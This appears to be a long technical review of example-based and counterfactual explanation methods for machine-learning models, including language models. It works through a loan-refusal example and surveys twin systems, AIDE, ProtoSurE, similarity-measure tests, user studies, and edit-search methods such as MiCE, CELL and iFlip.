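One remedy is to take the feature weights from the model being explained. Keane and Kenny call the result a twin system. A neural network makes the predictions, and a separate program explains them by finding similar past cases. Both use the same dataset, and the program's distance measure gives more weight to the features the network relies on. Keane and Kenny searched 1,102 papers and found 21 such systems, the earliest from 1999.

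Several ways of finding the weights need only query access. A Korean group's "sensitivity" method sets one feature to zero, records how far the output moves, and averages this over the whole dataset. The method fails for A because the model still refuses when any one of income, years in the job or missed payments is set to 0. In the pool of four, only the approved applicant's output changes, and only when income is set to 0, so the distance would compare only incomes.

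In 2005, an Irish group proposed weights specific to each prediction, found by fitting a weighted sum to the network's outputs on slightly changed versions of the input. LIME later used a similar method.

A simplified version for A uses all eight combinations of two values for each entry. Suppose the incomes are 28 and 32, the years are 1 and 3, and the missed payments are 1 and 0. The model refuses only the two combinations with an income of 28 and 1 year. Raising the income from 28 to 32 lowers the refusal rate from 50% to 0%, and so does raising the years from 1 to 3. Removing the missed payment doesn't change the rate. The weights are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

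Now suppose the explainer tries 1 and 2 missed payments instead. The refusal rate is 25% with 1 and 100% with 2, an effect of 75 points, while income and years have effects of 25 points each. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The distances from A change accordingly:

| Applicant (income, years, missed payments) | Equal weights | Weights from trying 0 and 1 missed payments | Weights from trying 1 and 2 missed payments |
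|---|---|---|---|
| (27, 1, 1), refused | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| (31, 1, 1), approved | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| (29, 0, 1), refused | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.022 |
| (28, 1, 2), refused | 0.067 | 0 | 0.120 |

In the middle column, the applicant with 2 missed payments becomes the nearest, at distance 0, although the model refuses that applicant for a reason that doesn't apply to A. The model ignores a first missed payment and refuses everyone with a second, and a single weight can't represent both facts. Weights also depend on which changes the explainer tried, so the explainer should report the weights with the examples.

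Even a distance that handled every such interaction might not help. Hüllermeier points out that users are unlikely to accept one case as an explanation of another if they can't understand why the two are similar.

With access to the network's weights, the explainer can compare cases more precisely by using contributions instead of activations. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, define contributions as the activations multiplied by the weights that connect them to the predicted class. Suppose a network's last layer has two activations, which are 2 and 1 for A, and their weights for "refuse" are 0.1 and 3. The contributions for A are 0.2 and 3. One applicant in the pool has activations of 2 and 0, and another has 0 and 1. The first is closer to A by activations (a distance of 1 against 2), but the second is much closer by contributions (0.2 against 3). The second's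 total score for refusal is 3.0, near A's 3.2, while the first's is only 0.2. Keane and colleagues report that this weighting beat the older methods in their tests.

The evidence is less encouraging for methods that only need to query the model. Keane and Kenny report that local weights did much better than global ones in the Korean group's work, but that in a later comparison, weights from LIME were not much better than global ones.

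### Which examples to show

The usual rule is to show the k nearest inputs, but there is no agreed value of k. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, list whether three neighbours are better than one as an open question. Hüllermeier recommends showing the mix of outputs among the k nearest, because a mixed group signals an uncertain prediction. That reading would be wrong for A, because the model refuses A every time even though the three nearest inputs include an approval. The mix shows that A is close to a point where the decision changes, which is more useful to A than a measure of confidence.

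Some methods show only inputs from the predicted class. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) picks three training images that are typical of that class, rather than the three nearest. The images are handwritten characters in Kannada, an Indian script that the reader may not know. When the classifier is wrong, the nearest images may look like the misread character and make the error seem reasonable. Typical images of the predicted class make it obvious that the character doesn't belong. This is a good way to expose an error, but a typical refused applicant, who might have 4 missed payments, would not explain A's own refusal.

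A refused applicant closer to the boundary can also be a more persuasive example. Keane and Kenny describe these *a fortiori* cases, which the Irish group chose for their persuasiveness even when they weren't the nearest. If the model had refused someone with an income of 29, 1 year in the job and no missed payments, that would justify refusing A better than the applicant with an income of 27 does, because the model would have turned down a stronger application. A still couldn't learn from it what would have led to approval.

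That requires a nearby case with a different output. Keane and colleagues call the closest such case the nearest unlike neighbour. For A, it is the applicant with an income of 31.

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, combine examples from both sides. Their method measures the influence of each training example, which is positive if leaving it out of training would have made the model fit the input's label less well. It then sorts the examples into four groups:

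| | Same class as the prediction | Different class |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support: similar cases with this outcome | Support by contrast: what the input would have to resemble to get the other outcome |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast: cases of this class that the input doesn't resemble | Oppose: similar cases with the other outcome |

AIDE chooses which groups to show based on the reader's purpose. For a correct prediction, it shows both groups with positive influence. For an ambiguous one, it shows the support and oppose groups so the reader can weigh the two outcomes. For a wrong one, it shows all four groups. Within each group, it favours examples that are influential, close to the input and different from one another.

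One case from Nematov and colleagues shows what the contrast adds. A classifier had labelled a picture of a fish as a dog. The training pictures that directly supported the prediction all contained people, while the fish pictures that supported it by contrast did not. The researchers suspected that the model was using people as a sign of dogs, looked at other misclassified fish, and found people in those pictures too. The directly supporting pictures alone would have hinted at this, but they could also contain people just because dogs are often photographed with their owners.

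AIDE was also tested on a spam filter with rules planted in its training data, to see whether the examples would reveal them. One test added 110 French messages, 88 of them labelled as spam. When the filter then judged a new French message, 99% of AIDE's supporting examples were French, against 93% for a plain ranking by influence. The gap was wider for a rule that short messages with a question mark are spam, at 88% against 52%. These rules were strong and the filter had learned them well, so the results show that AIDE can find the reason for a prediction when that reason is simple.

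AIDE needs the training data, its labels and the model's gradients, which a customer doesn't have. It also handles only two classes. But its idea of choosing some near cases with the same output and some with a different one carries over to the lender's pool, with the model's outputs replacing the labels.

### Random choice and coverage

The highest-ranked examples can be a bad selection even when the ranking is sound. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested this with three language models of up to about a billion parameters. For each of 1,000 inputs, they ranked about 86,600 training documents and selected a handful by various rules. They scored a selection by how well it could reproduce the gradient of the model's output:

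score = 10 × log₁₀(‖g‖² / ‖g − m‖²)

Here g is the gradient for the output being explained, and m is a weighted average of the selected documents' gradients that comes close to it. The score is 0 if m is no closer to g than a list of zeros would be, and negative if it is further away. With ten documents, the scores in decibels were:

| Selection rule | Ranking by estimated influence | Ranking by word overlap (BM25) |
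|---|---|---|
| Top ten | −22.87 | 22.24 |
| AIDE's rule, without the parts that need classes | −20.70 | 22.08 |
| Half ranking, half coverage | −20.26 | 30.00 |
| Coverage alone | −19.54 | 15.50 |
| Random | −2.57 | −2.57 |
| Bottom ten | −0.14 | −1.01 |

The documents estimated to have influenced the output most did far worse than documents drawn at random. Schoenegger and Roth point to two known problems with such rankings. The top documents tend to include outliers that rank highly for almost any input, and they tend to resemble each other. In one example, the top five included several documents with nearly identical prompts.

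Part of the gap may come from the score. The weights in the average can't be negative and must add up to 1, so ten documents with very large gradients produce a large m that the weights can't scale down. Ten documents with tiny gradients produce an m near zero and a score near 0. This may be the only reason the bottom ten scored as they did, so their result is little reason to show them to anyone. When the researchers trained the model further on the selected documents, the score's correlation with the gain in the original output's likelihood was only 0.09 overall, though it was 0.58 among selections that scored above 0.

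Their coverage rule is meant to avoid repetition. It starts from the 100 highest-ranked documents and looks for a small set S in which every one of the 100 has a close match:

coverage(S) = the sum, over all 100 documents, of each one's similarity to its nearest document in S

At each step, the rule adds the one document that scores best when the gain in coverage is weighed against the document's place in the original ranking. A document that duplicates an earlier choice adds almost no coverage, so the rule skips it. Combining coverage with word overlap gave the best score in the table, but coverage alone did worse than taking the top ten documents by word overlap.

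Schoenegger and Roth select training documents and measure them with gradients, so their numbers don't apply to a pool of past loan applications. Only the lesson about selection carries over, which is that an explainer should check any selection rule against a random draw and avoid filling several places with near-duplicates.

The coverage rule compares inputs and ignores outputs, so it can choose examples that all have the same output. If similarity is 1 minus Gower's distance, the coverage rule alone picks the lender's applicant with an income of 27 first, then the one with 2 missed payments, then the one with 0 years in the job. The approved applicant comes last of the four, because an application with an income of 31 is nearly a duplicate of one with 27. Three examples chosen this way would all be refusals, and would again fail to show the income threshold. The lender should therefore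 apply the rule separately to the refusals and the approvals.

### A readable substitute

*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) presents ProtoSurE, which instead trains a second, simpler model to give the same answers as a language model that classifies texts. It then explains the language model's answers by how the simpler model reached them. The simpler model is trained on texts paired with the language model's own outputs, so it needs no correct labels.

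The simpler model splits a text into sentences and turns each one into a list of numbers. It compares each list with a set of prototypes, which start as the centres of clusters of similar sentences and shift during training. To make a prototype readable, the system displays the training sentence closest to it. Each prototype has a learned weight for each class, and a sentence's contribution is its similarity to the prototype multiplied by that weight. In an illustration with a hotel review, the largest contributions were:

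| Sentence in the review | Nearest prototype | Similarity | Weight for "positive" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless room, comfortable bed | Cleanliness | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Helpful staff | Service | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Breakfast exceeded expectations | Breakfast | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The total is 2.02 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative". This kind of explanation resembles a set of nearest examples, except that each sentence gets its own set and the reader can see how much each example counted.

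On average, the simpler model agreed with the language models' answers 89.6% of the time. With only 128 hotel reviews, it matched Llama 3.1 8B on 96.5% of cases, and with 1,024 it matched 98.4%. The full method also uses scores from inside the language model that show which words influenced its answer. Leaving these scores out lowered average agreement for Llama 3.1 8B only from 91.9% to 91.1%, so someone without access to the model's internals loses little.

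High agreement with the language model is only limited evidence that the simpler model works the same way. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no task must agree at least 90% of the time, even if they work differently. In the roughly one case in ten where the simpler model disagrees, its explanation is for an answer that the language model didn't give, so the explainer should discard those cases.

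Wei and colleagues also tested whether deleting the sentences that ProtoSurE picked out changed the language model's answer. ProtoSurE did better on average than four standard methods that score words. With GPT-4o mini, though, its advantage was tiny, because deleting its chosen sentences lowered the model's probability by only 0.005. A hotel review often praises the hotel several times, so deleting any one or two sentences may change little.

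An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Explain* (2025), lists further limits. The system assumes that each sentence makes sense by itself, and the researchers tested it only in English. The assumption would cause trouble with "I missed one payment. It was the bank's error." in A's covering letter, because the meaning of "It" is unclear without the first sentence. The simpler model would match each sentence to a prototype without connecting the two.

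## Testing whether the nearest examples explain the prediction

Nearest examples record real outputs, but the model may have refused one of A's neighbours for a reason that doesn't apply to A.

The explainer should therefore state what the examples are meant to show. Most readers will take them to mean that the model refused these applicants for the same reason as A, so this is the claim to test. If true, it would explain A's refusal. The records already show that the model also refused some applicants who resemble A, so that needs no test, but it doesn't explain why the model refused A.

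### Counting neighbours with the same output

A quick check is to count how many of the nearest examples have the same output as the input. The model refused two of the three applicants nearest to A, but that means little without a comparison to applicants drawn at random. Suppose the model refused 30% of the full pool of 500 applications. Three random applications would include at least two refusals about 22% of the time, so two out of three is weak evidence that the distance measure finds applicants whom the model treats like A. Seven refusals among the ten nearest would be much stronger evidence, because ten random applications would include at least seven only about 1% of the time.

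Checking one applicant is also only a small test of the distance, so the explainer can repeat the count for the whole pool, predicting the model's output on each application from the majority among its three nearest neighbours. Always predicting approval would be right for 70% of the pool. If the predictions from neighbours are no more accurate, the distance probably leaves out whatever the model's decisions depend on.

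The nearest examples can be useful even when one applicant's count is low. A learns more from the approved neighbour with an income of 31 than from any of the refused ones, although that neighbour lowers A's count. A high count can also mislead, because the model can refuse two people for different reasons.

### Editing what the examples share

The refused applicant with 2 missed payments looks almost identical to A, but the model refused that applicant on the other ground in the lender's rule. The explainer can discover this without knowing the rule by making the same edit to A and to every refused neighbour, and then rerunning the model:

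| Applicant (income, years, missed payments) | Income raised to 32 | Missed payments cleared | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (28, 1, 1) | approved | refused | approved |
| (27, 1, 1) | approved | refused | approved |
| (29, 0, 1) | approved | refused | approved |
| (28, 1, 2) | refused | refused | approved |

A higher income reverses the decision for A and two of the neighbours, but not for the neighbour with 2 missed payments, so the explainer should drop that applicant from the explanation. Raising everyone's years in the job to 3 also separates that applicant from the others.

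The edit should set the income to the same value for everyone, because adding 2 to each would leave the applicant whose income is 27 still under the threshold. With a language model whose answers vary, the 12 edited applications would need about 20 runs each, costing roughly $7 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. The check can show that two applicants differ, but it can't prove that they are alike, since their predictions might change differently under an edit that nobody tried.

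When a neighbour has the opposite output, the explainer needs to find which difference from A changed the prediction. The approved applicant with an income of 31 differs from A only in income, so income made the difference. If the nearest approved applicant also had 3 years in the job and no missed payments, the explainer would have to copy those values into A's application one at a time to see which ones change the output.

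### Three tests of similarity measures

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compared 14 ways of measuring similarity between an input and a model's training examples. They used three tests, which they describe as minimal requirements:

- **Model randomisation.** They ranked the training examples by similarity to an input, once with the trained model and once with a copy whose weights were random. If the two rankings match, the measure ignores the model.
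- **Identical class.** The most similar example should belong to the class that the model predicted for the input.
- **Identical subclass.** They merged a dataset's classes at random into two and trained a model on the merged classes. If cats and frogs landed in the same class, the most similar example to a cat should still be a cat.

They ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables, with small neural networks and logistic regression, a simple model that scores each class by a weighted sum of the inputs. In the results below, cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size, while the dot product also grows with their size:

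| Measure | Randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, cosine | failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Last hidden layer's activations, cosine | passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| All hidden layers' activations, cosine | failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence functions | passed | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Gradients, dot product | passed | 70.1% | 40.3% |
| Gradients, cosine | passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

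Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. Every measure that passed the randomisation test uses the model's internals. The measures that work with query access compare raw inputs, and they fail the test because they rank examples the same way for any model. Gower's distance, word overlap and separate sentence embeddings would fail for the same reason.

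This failure is less damaging if the explainer shows the model's own output beside each example, because the outputs depend on the model. But those outputs are then the only information the examples give about the model, which is why the counts and edits matter. Feature weights found by querying the model, as in some twin systems, also depend on the model, but Hanawa and colleagues didn't test them. An explainer could recompute these weights from a different model that also refuses A. If the same neighbours come back, the weights have added nothing to the explanation.

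The randomisation test also had a generous pass mark. On one of the tables, rankings based on the last hidden layer still had a correlation of about 0.6 with those from the random network.

The near-perfect score of gradient cosine on the identical-class test owes a lot to how the measure works. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it reduces to:

similarity = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′)

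Here x and x′ are the two inputs, and each r lists the model's class probabilities for one of them, with 1 subtracted from the probability of its labelled class (or, for the input being explained, the predicted class). Suppose the model gives A a 90% chance of refusal and a 10% chance of approval. Then r is (−0.1, 0.1). A training example labelled "refused" with an 80% chance of refusal has r = (−0.2, 0.2), so the first cosine is 1. An example labelled "approved" with a 30% chance of refusal has r = (0.3, −0.3), so the first cosine is −1.

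With two classes, the first cosine is always 1 for examples of the same class and −1 for the others. So if all the inputs are positive, every example of the same class ranks above every example of the other class. In the experiments, the measure scored 100% on this test with logistic regression on all six datasets. An explainer could get the same score by discarding every example with a different output. For A, that would remove the approved applicant with an income of 31.

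Hanawa and colleagues use the identical-class test to check plausibility, since a reader would distrust the explanation "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog". They limit their conclusions to examples that support a prediction. The subclass test is harder to pass by construction, because the first cosine alone did no better than chance on it.

Their results for raw inputs, the most useful to someone with only query access, varied widely. When the model was a neural network, the nearest example by cosine similarity had the predicted class 94% of the time for handwritten digits and 91% for one of the tabular datasets, but only 47% for news articles and 29% for small colour photographs. Nobody can tell in advance how well a simple distance will work on loan applications, so the lender has to measure it on its own pool.

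### Examples that keep returning

Influence functions and the dot product of gradients did badly because a few training examples with very large gradients kept ranking highest, whatever the input. Suppose the input's gradient has size 1. A good match whose gradient has size 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9 on the dot product, while an outlier whose gradient has size 20 and a cosine of only 0.1 scores 2. Cosine similarity removes this advantage, but this doesn't always help much. When Hanawa and colleagues switched influence functions to cosine, the identical-class score rose from 29% to 99% for a network that sorted questions by type, but only from 10% to 12% for one that classified photographs.

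Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, found that the examples that returned most often were usually ones the model had fitted badly, such as ambiguous pictures that even a person would struggle to label. They propose three ways to detect the problem, which need only the lists of examples that an explainer has chosen:

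- the share of explanations in which each example appears
- the number of different examples that appear in any explanation
- the average overlap between two explanations, which is the number of examples they share divided by the number of different examples in the two together

If the lender shows three neighbours from a pool of 500 applications, an average application will appear in about 0.6% of explanations. One that appears in 10% of them gives little information about any particular applicant, and the lender should check why it appears so often.

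Removing such examples automatically can also remove relevant ones. Relative influence, a variant of influence functions, gives lower scores to examples that affect the model's predictions in general. When Nematov and colleagues chose five examples per picture, it cut the average overlap between explanations from 0.14 to 0.03 and raised the examples' similarity to the picture from 0.52 to 0.76. But when they planted labelling rules in a set of text messages, such as "all French messages are spam", only 30% of the examples it chose were messages covered by the rule, compared with 80% for ordinary influence functions. The model found it hard to fit the messages that followed or broke the rule, so the method treated them as outliers. Similarly, an unusual application may be the best match for another applicant who is unusual in the same way.

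Under Gower's distance, an extreme application is far from almost all others and will rarely be a nearest neighbour. Duplicates are a bigger risk. If one person applied three times with small changes, those applications could fill all three places and give three matching outputs out of three, though they are one case. The explainer should count people rather than applications, and check how far the chosen examples are from one another.

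### What people do with nearest examples

People often prefer nearest examples to other explanations. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed 455 people a model's prediction with two explanations at a time and asked which was better, collecting 4,970 answers. When nearest examples were one of the two, people chose them 89.6% of the time for images, 84.8% for heart recordings and 70.9% for spoken words. For the sentiment of short posts, the figure was only 43.7%, and people preferred LIME's highlighted words, partly because the nearest posts could look unrelated.

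These figures measure plausibility, because nobody checked whether the participants understood the model better. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of a bird-identification app, participants agreed that examples were easy to understand, but many called them uninformative.

Other studies measured what people could do with the examples. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether an image classifier's label was right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap of the important pixels or the three nearest training images from the predicted class. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people judge whether someone earned over $50,000, or guess a person's profession from a biography. In *Won't you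 see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a picture as being about baseball.

| Task | Nearest examples | Heatmap or feature scores | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label right? (everyday objects) | 76.1% | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| Is the label right? (dog breeds) | 57.2% | 60.6% | 61.7% |
| Income over $50,000? | 71.1% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
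| Profession from a biography | 71.2% | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| What will the classifier say? | 71.5% | not tested | 64.0% |

Nearest examples helped in four of the five tasks, but the tasks and baselines differ. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the classifier was wrong on about two thirds of the images, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on dog breeds. The nearest examples lowered accuracy on dog breeds mainly when the images had been altered, because they often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. On unaltered dog pictures, weighted to match how often the classifier is right in practice, people shown nearest examples did best, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for the classifier alone.

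A reader who sees neighbours only from the predicted breed can't compare that breed with the alternatives. *PCNN* (2023) reports that showing people one neighbour from each of several likely classes improved their accuracy.

All of this shows whether people can spot a wrong prediction, which is different from knowing why the model made it. The study by Chen and colleagues illustrates the difference. Participants saw the two nearest training cases, each with the model's prediction and the correct answer. When the model had been wrong on both, they took that as a warning and often overruled its new prediction. The warning was reliable because, in the cases they saw, whenever the model was wrong on both neighbours, it was also wrong about the person in question.

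A lender can't easily copy this, because the correct answer for a past applicant is whether they would have repaid, and nobody learns that about people the model refused. The study was also small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. They always did the task without the model first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but only marginal for incomes (p = 0.07).

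The baseball study comes closest to testing whether people understood the model. Participants who saw four neighbours per picture correctly predicted an average of 14.3 of the classifier's last 20 outputs, compared with 12.8 for those who saw none. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so a participant could have scored 14 by labelling every picture correctly and assuming the classifier would agree.

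The neighbours helped most when they belonged to the class the classifier chose, and made predictions worse when few of them did. They also made people less accurate when judging the pictures themselves. In the last 20 pictures, people with neighbours correctly said whether the picture was about baseball 93.4% of the time, compared with about 98% for people without them. An applicant near the boundary, such as A, may get misleading neighbours when an explanation matters most.

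Matching the examples to the reader may matter too. In *I-CEE* (2023), a study with 100 people, example images chosen to suit each person's expertise made people significantly better at predicting an image classifier's decisions.

### Evidence on language models

None of these studies showed people the nearest examples for a large language model's answers. The text classifier in the biography study counted words, and the text networks that Hanawa and colleagues tested had under 30,000 parameters. An earlier text study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), used a simple linear classifier to help people spot fake hotel reviews, with 80 people in each version. When people saw only an explanation, either two similar reviews (one real and one fake) or highlighted words, their accuracy rose only slightly, but showing them the classifier's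 prediction raised it by over 20% in relative terms.

Schoenegger and Roth did use language models in their 2026 experiments, but the models were small and no readers took part. They also caution that their score measures whether the examples are relevant to the output, which is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

A lender whose language model replies only "approve", "refuse" or "refer" can still count matching outputs and edit shared features. Free text is harder because the explainer first has to sort the answers into groups, and the number of matches depends on the grouping. Two answers that recommend surgery match if answers are grouped only by whether they recommend it, but may not match if they are also grouped by urgency.

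## Searching for a contrastive explanation

The approved neighbour with an income of 31 suggested that a slightly higher income would have been enough for A, but that applicant was in the pool only by chance. With query access, the explainer can write new applications that differ a little from A's, run the model on them, and look for the closest one the model approves.

### The closest input that gets the foil

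McAleese and Keane write the task as an optimisation problem. With the foil included, it is:

x* = the x′ with the smallest d(x, x′) for which f(x′) = foil

Here x is the original input, x′ is a changed version of it, f(x′) is the explained model's output for x′, and d is a distance such as Gower's. The solution x* is the counterfactual. If the model's answers vary between runs, the explainer has to decide what counts as f(x′) = foil, for example at least 15 approvals in 20 runs.

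Some methods replace the strict condition with a sum to minimise, which El Zini and Awad (2022), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, give as:

loss(f(x′), foil) + λ × d(x, x′)

The loss is large when the output is far from the foil, and λ sets how much a bigger change adds to the sum. The sum can guide the search before any edit has worked, but it can be lowest for an edit that doesn't work. Applicant D has an income of 28, 1 year in the job and 3 missed payments. The closest approved version of D has an income of 30 and 1 missed payment, at a distance of 0.14. If the loss is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and λ is 10, that version scores 1.4. Leaving D's application unchanged scores 1, so the search would choose no change, and D would still be refused.

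A's form is short enough to search completely. The explainer lists the whole-number changes and tests them in order of distance. Incomes of 27 and 29 come first, at a distance of 0.003, and the model refuses both. Incomes of 26 and 30 come next, at 0.007, and the model approves 30. No other whole-number change is closer, so the explainer finds the closest counterfactual after testing at most four applications.

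A covering letter is too long for this. With 300 words and 1,000 possible replacements for each, there are 300,000 ways to change one word and about 45 billion ways to change two. Search methods for text therefore test only a small part of the possibilities, in a loop:

1. Propose one or more changed inputs.
2. Run the explained model on them.
3. Score each one by its output and its distance from the original.
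4. Keep the best ones, or revise them.
5. Stop when one gets the foil, or when the budget runs out.

A loop like this can stop at a counterfactual that isn't the closest. Suppose the first proposal gives A an income of 40, 3 years in the job and no missed payments. The model approves, and the explainer undoes the changes one by one. The model still approves after the explainer restores the missed payment and then the 1 year in the job. The explainer then lowers the income to 30, the lowest that works. If the explainer had restored the income before the years, the search would have ended at 2 years in the job, which is five times as far from A. Undoing anything more at that point brings back the refusal, so the loop can't detect that a closer counterfactual exists.

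If the model's answers vary between runs, the search can also end too early because the model approved an edit by chance. The explainer should therefore rerun the model on that edit before reporting it.

### MiCE and editing text for a classifier

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced an early search method for text. In one reading-comprehension example, a model had to say how Ann and her children would travel to Linda's home, and it answered "by train". To explain why it didn't answer "on foot", MiCE edited Linda's letter, changing her offer to meet Ann "at the train station" to an offer to meet her "at your home on foot". The model then answered "on foot".

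MiCE uses a second model, called the editor, which fills gaps in a text. In the first stage, MiCE uses the explained model's gradients to find the words that most influence a label. It blanks out the most influential 20% to 55%, and the editor learns to restore them from the rest of the text and the label. In the second stage, MiCE blanks out words in the text to be explained and gives the editor the foil as the label. For example, if the foil is "negative", the editor will fill the gaps in a positive film review with negative words.

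To blank out as few words as possible, the method runs a four-step binary search over the share of words to blank out, between 0% and 55%, and generates 15 fillings at each step. It keeps the three edited texts for which the explained model gives the foil the highest probability, and edits them again for up to three rounds. It stops when the model predicts the foil for one of them. Each round after the first needs 180 generated texts and 180 runs of the explained model. Editing a film review of about 230 tokens took 15 seconds on average.

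Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on three classifiers built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. They also ran a version that chose the words to blank out at random. Edit size is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of words in the original:

| Task | Flip rate, words chosen by gradients | Edit size | Flip rate, words chosen at random | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
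| Film-review sentiment | 100% | 17.3% | 100% | 25.7% |
| Topic of a newsgroup post | 99.2% | 26.1% | 96.8% | 37.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 91.5% | 33.1% | 79.9% | 44.0% |

Using gradients to choose which words to change mostly made the edits smaller. Someone without access to gradients could choose words at random and accept larger edits. However, the search also ranks texts by the model's probabilities, which a service may not provide.

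Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the edits aren't strictly minimal, because part of an edit might have been enough by itself. They also compared MiCE's edits with those people had made to reverse the sentiment of 76 film reviews. The edits were similar in size, at 17.9% for MiCE and 14.9% for people. But MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed, so there was usually more than one way to flip the prediction.

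### CELL and open-ended answers

When a language model writes a paragraph of advice, there is no label to flip. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, replaced the label with a score that compares the two answers:

minimise the number of edits between x₀ and x, subject to g(x₀, LLM(x₀), LLM(x)) ≥ δ

Here x₀ is the original prompt, x is an edited one, and LLM(x) is the model's response to x. The user chooses the scoring function g and the threshold δ, and so decides what counts as a different answer. Luss and colleagues used three scoring functions:

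- **Contradiction.** A classifier estimates the probability that the new response contradicts the original one. The score subtracts its estimate for the original response compared with itself.
- **Preference.** A model trained on human preferences estimates how much less helpful the new response is.
- **Dissimilar summaries.** The score rises as the two prompts share more wording and the two responses share less.

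In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question about right-wing conservatism by describing political trends as complex. When CELL removed the word "right-wing", the model gave the opposite answer.

CELL needs only query access to the model it explains. It splits the prompt into pieces of one to three words and uses a separate gap-filling model to replace a piece with other text. The simplest search, m-CELL, tries every piece, keeps the best edit, then repeats with the remaining pieces. A prompt with n pieces can take n(n + 1)/2 runs of the explained model, or 5,050 runs for 100 pieces.

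The full version of CELL has a fixed query budget. It starts from several edited prompts, some made from the original and some from edits it has already tried. It tests a few variations of each, drops about half of the prompts, and uses more queries to test variations of the rest. If nothing has passed the threshold, it starts again with a new set. When it explained summaries of news articles, the number of queries levelled off as the articles grew longer.

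The main test used 500 prompts on moral questions and seven temperature settings, from 0.25 to 1.75. CELL found a contradicting response for 75% to 85% of the prompts. In the baseline, a language model rewrote each prompt once, with instructions to elicit a contradicting response with as few edits as possible. This worked for 12% to 15% of the prompts.

The comparison shows that searching beats guessing once, but it is weaker evidence for CELL's particular search method. The baseline had one attempt and no feedback. Both CELL's search and the final evaluation relied on a classifier that detects contradictions, so CELL was searching for something close to what the test measured. The score also uses the wrong reference for a model whose answers vary. It compares the original response with itself, but a second response to the unchanged prompt would show how often the model contradicts itself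 without any change to the prompt. The baseline's low rate suggests that this is uncommon in one attempt, but CELL makes many attempts, so it is more likely to find such a contradiction by chance.

CELL's advantage over m-CELL was smaller. In separate runs with the contradiction score, CELL passed its threshold for 58% to 79% of prompts and m-CELL for 54% to 66%, depending on the model and the length of the pieces. CELL's edits changed 19% to 32% of the words, which at the upper end is too much to count as a small change to the same question.

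### iFlip and feedback after a failed edit

Newer methods ask a general language model to write the edit, which removes the need to train an editor, but the edit often fails. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FITCF*, found that when Llama 3 8B first listed the important words in news articles, the list included words that weren't in the article in 64.5% of cases. They reduced such errors by taking the important words from a separate classifier based on the 2018 language model BERT, and by showing the language model only example edits that had changed this classifier's label. Their flip rates count changes in the label given by the language model that wrote the edit, so a high rate doesn't show that the edits would change the label given by the BERT classifier or any other model.

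Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, put the explained model inside the loop. Their method, iFlip, has three steps:

1. **Generation.** The editor, a language model, receives the text, its current label and the foil, and writes an edited text.
2. **Verification.** The explained model classifies the edited text. If the label is the foil, iFlip returns the text and stops.
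3. **Refinement.** Otherwise the editor receives its failed attempt with feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The researchers tried three kinds of feedback. The first is the explained model's confidence, the probability of the label it chose. The second is a list of the words that most influenced the prediction, scored by one of four methods. LIME and SHAP need only query access, while the other two need the model's internals. The third is the editor's written critique of its own edit. For A's letter, the confidence feedback might be "still refused, 81%", and the critique might be "the letter now mentions a raise but still gives the old salary".

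Wang and colleagues used three open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters as editors to explain much smaller models. The main results are for classifiers based on BERT, so they don't show how well large language models can be explained. BERT always gives the same label for the same text, so one run is enough to verify an edit.

The table gives results with Llama 3.3 70B as the editor. The first number is the flip rate. The second is the similarity between the original and edited texts, measured with sentence embeddings, where 1 means the same meaning:

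| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | Sentence pairs, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt (FIZLE) | 92.4%, 0.87 | 41.6%, 0.71 | 40.2%, 0.90 | 53.4%, 0.93 |
| Prompt with important words (CGG) | 88.7%, 0.87 | 52.6%, 0.69 | 30.7%, 0.85 | 27.1%, 0.94 |
| Self-reflection without checking (Causal What-Ifs) | 92.2%, 0.79 | 63.6%, 0.46 | 37.2%, 0.82 | 42.0%, 0.90 |
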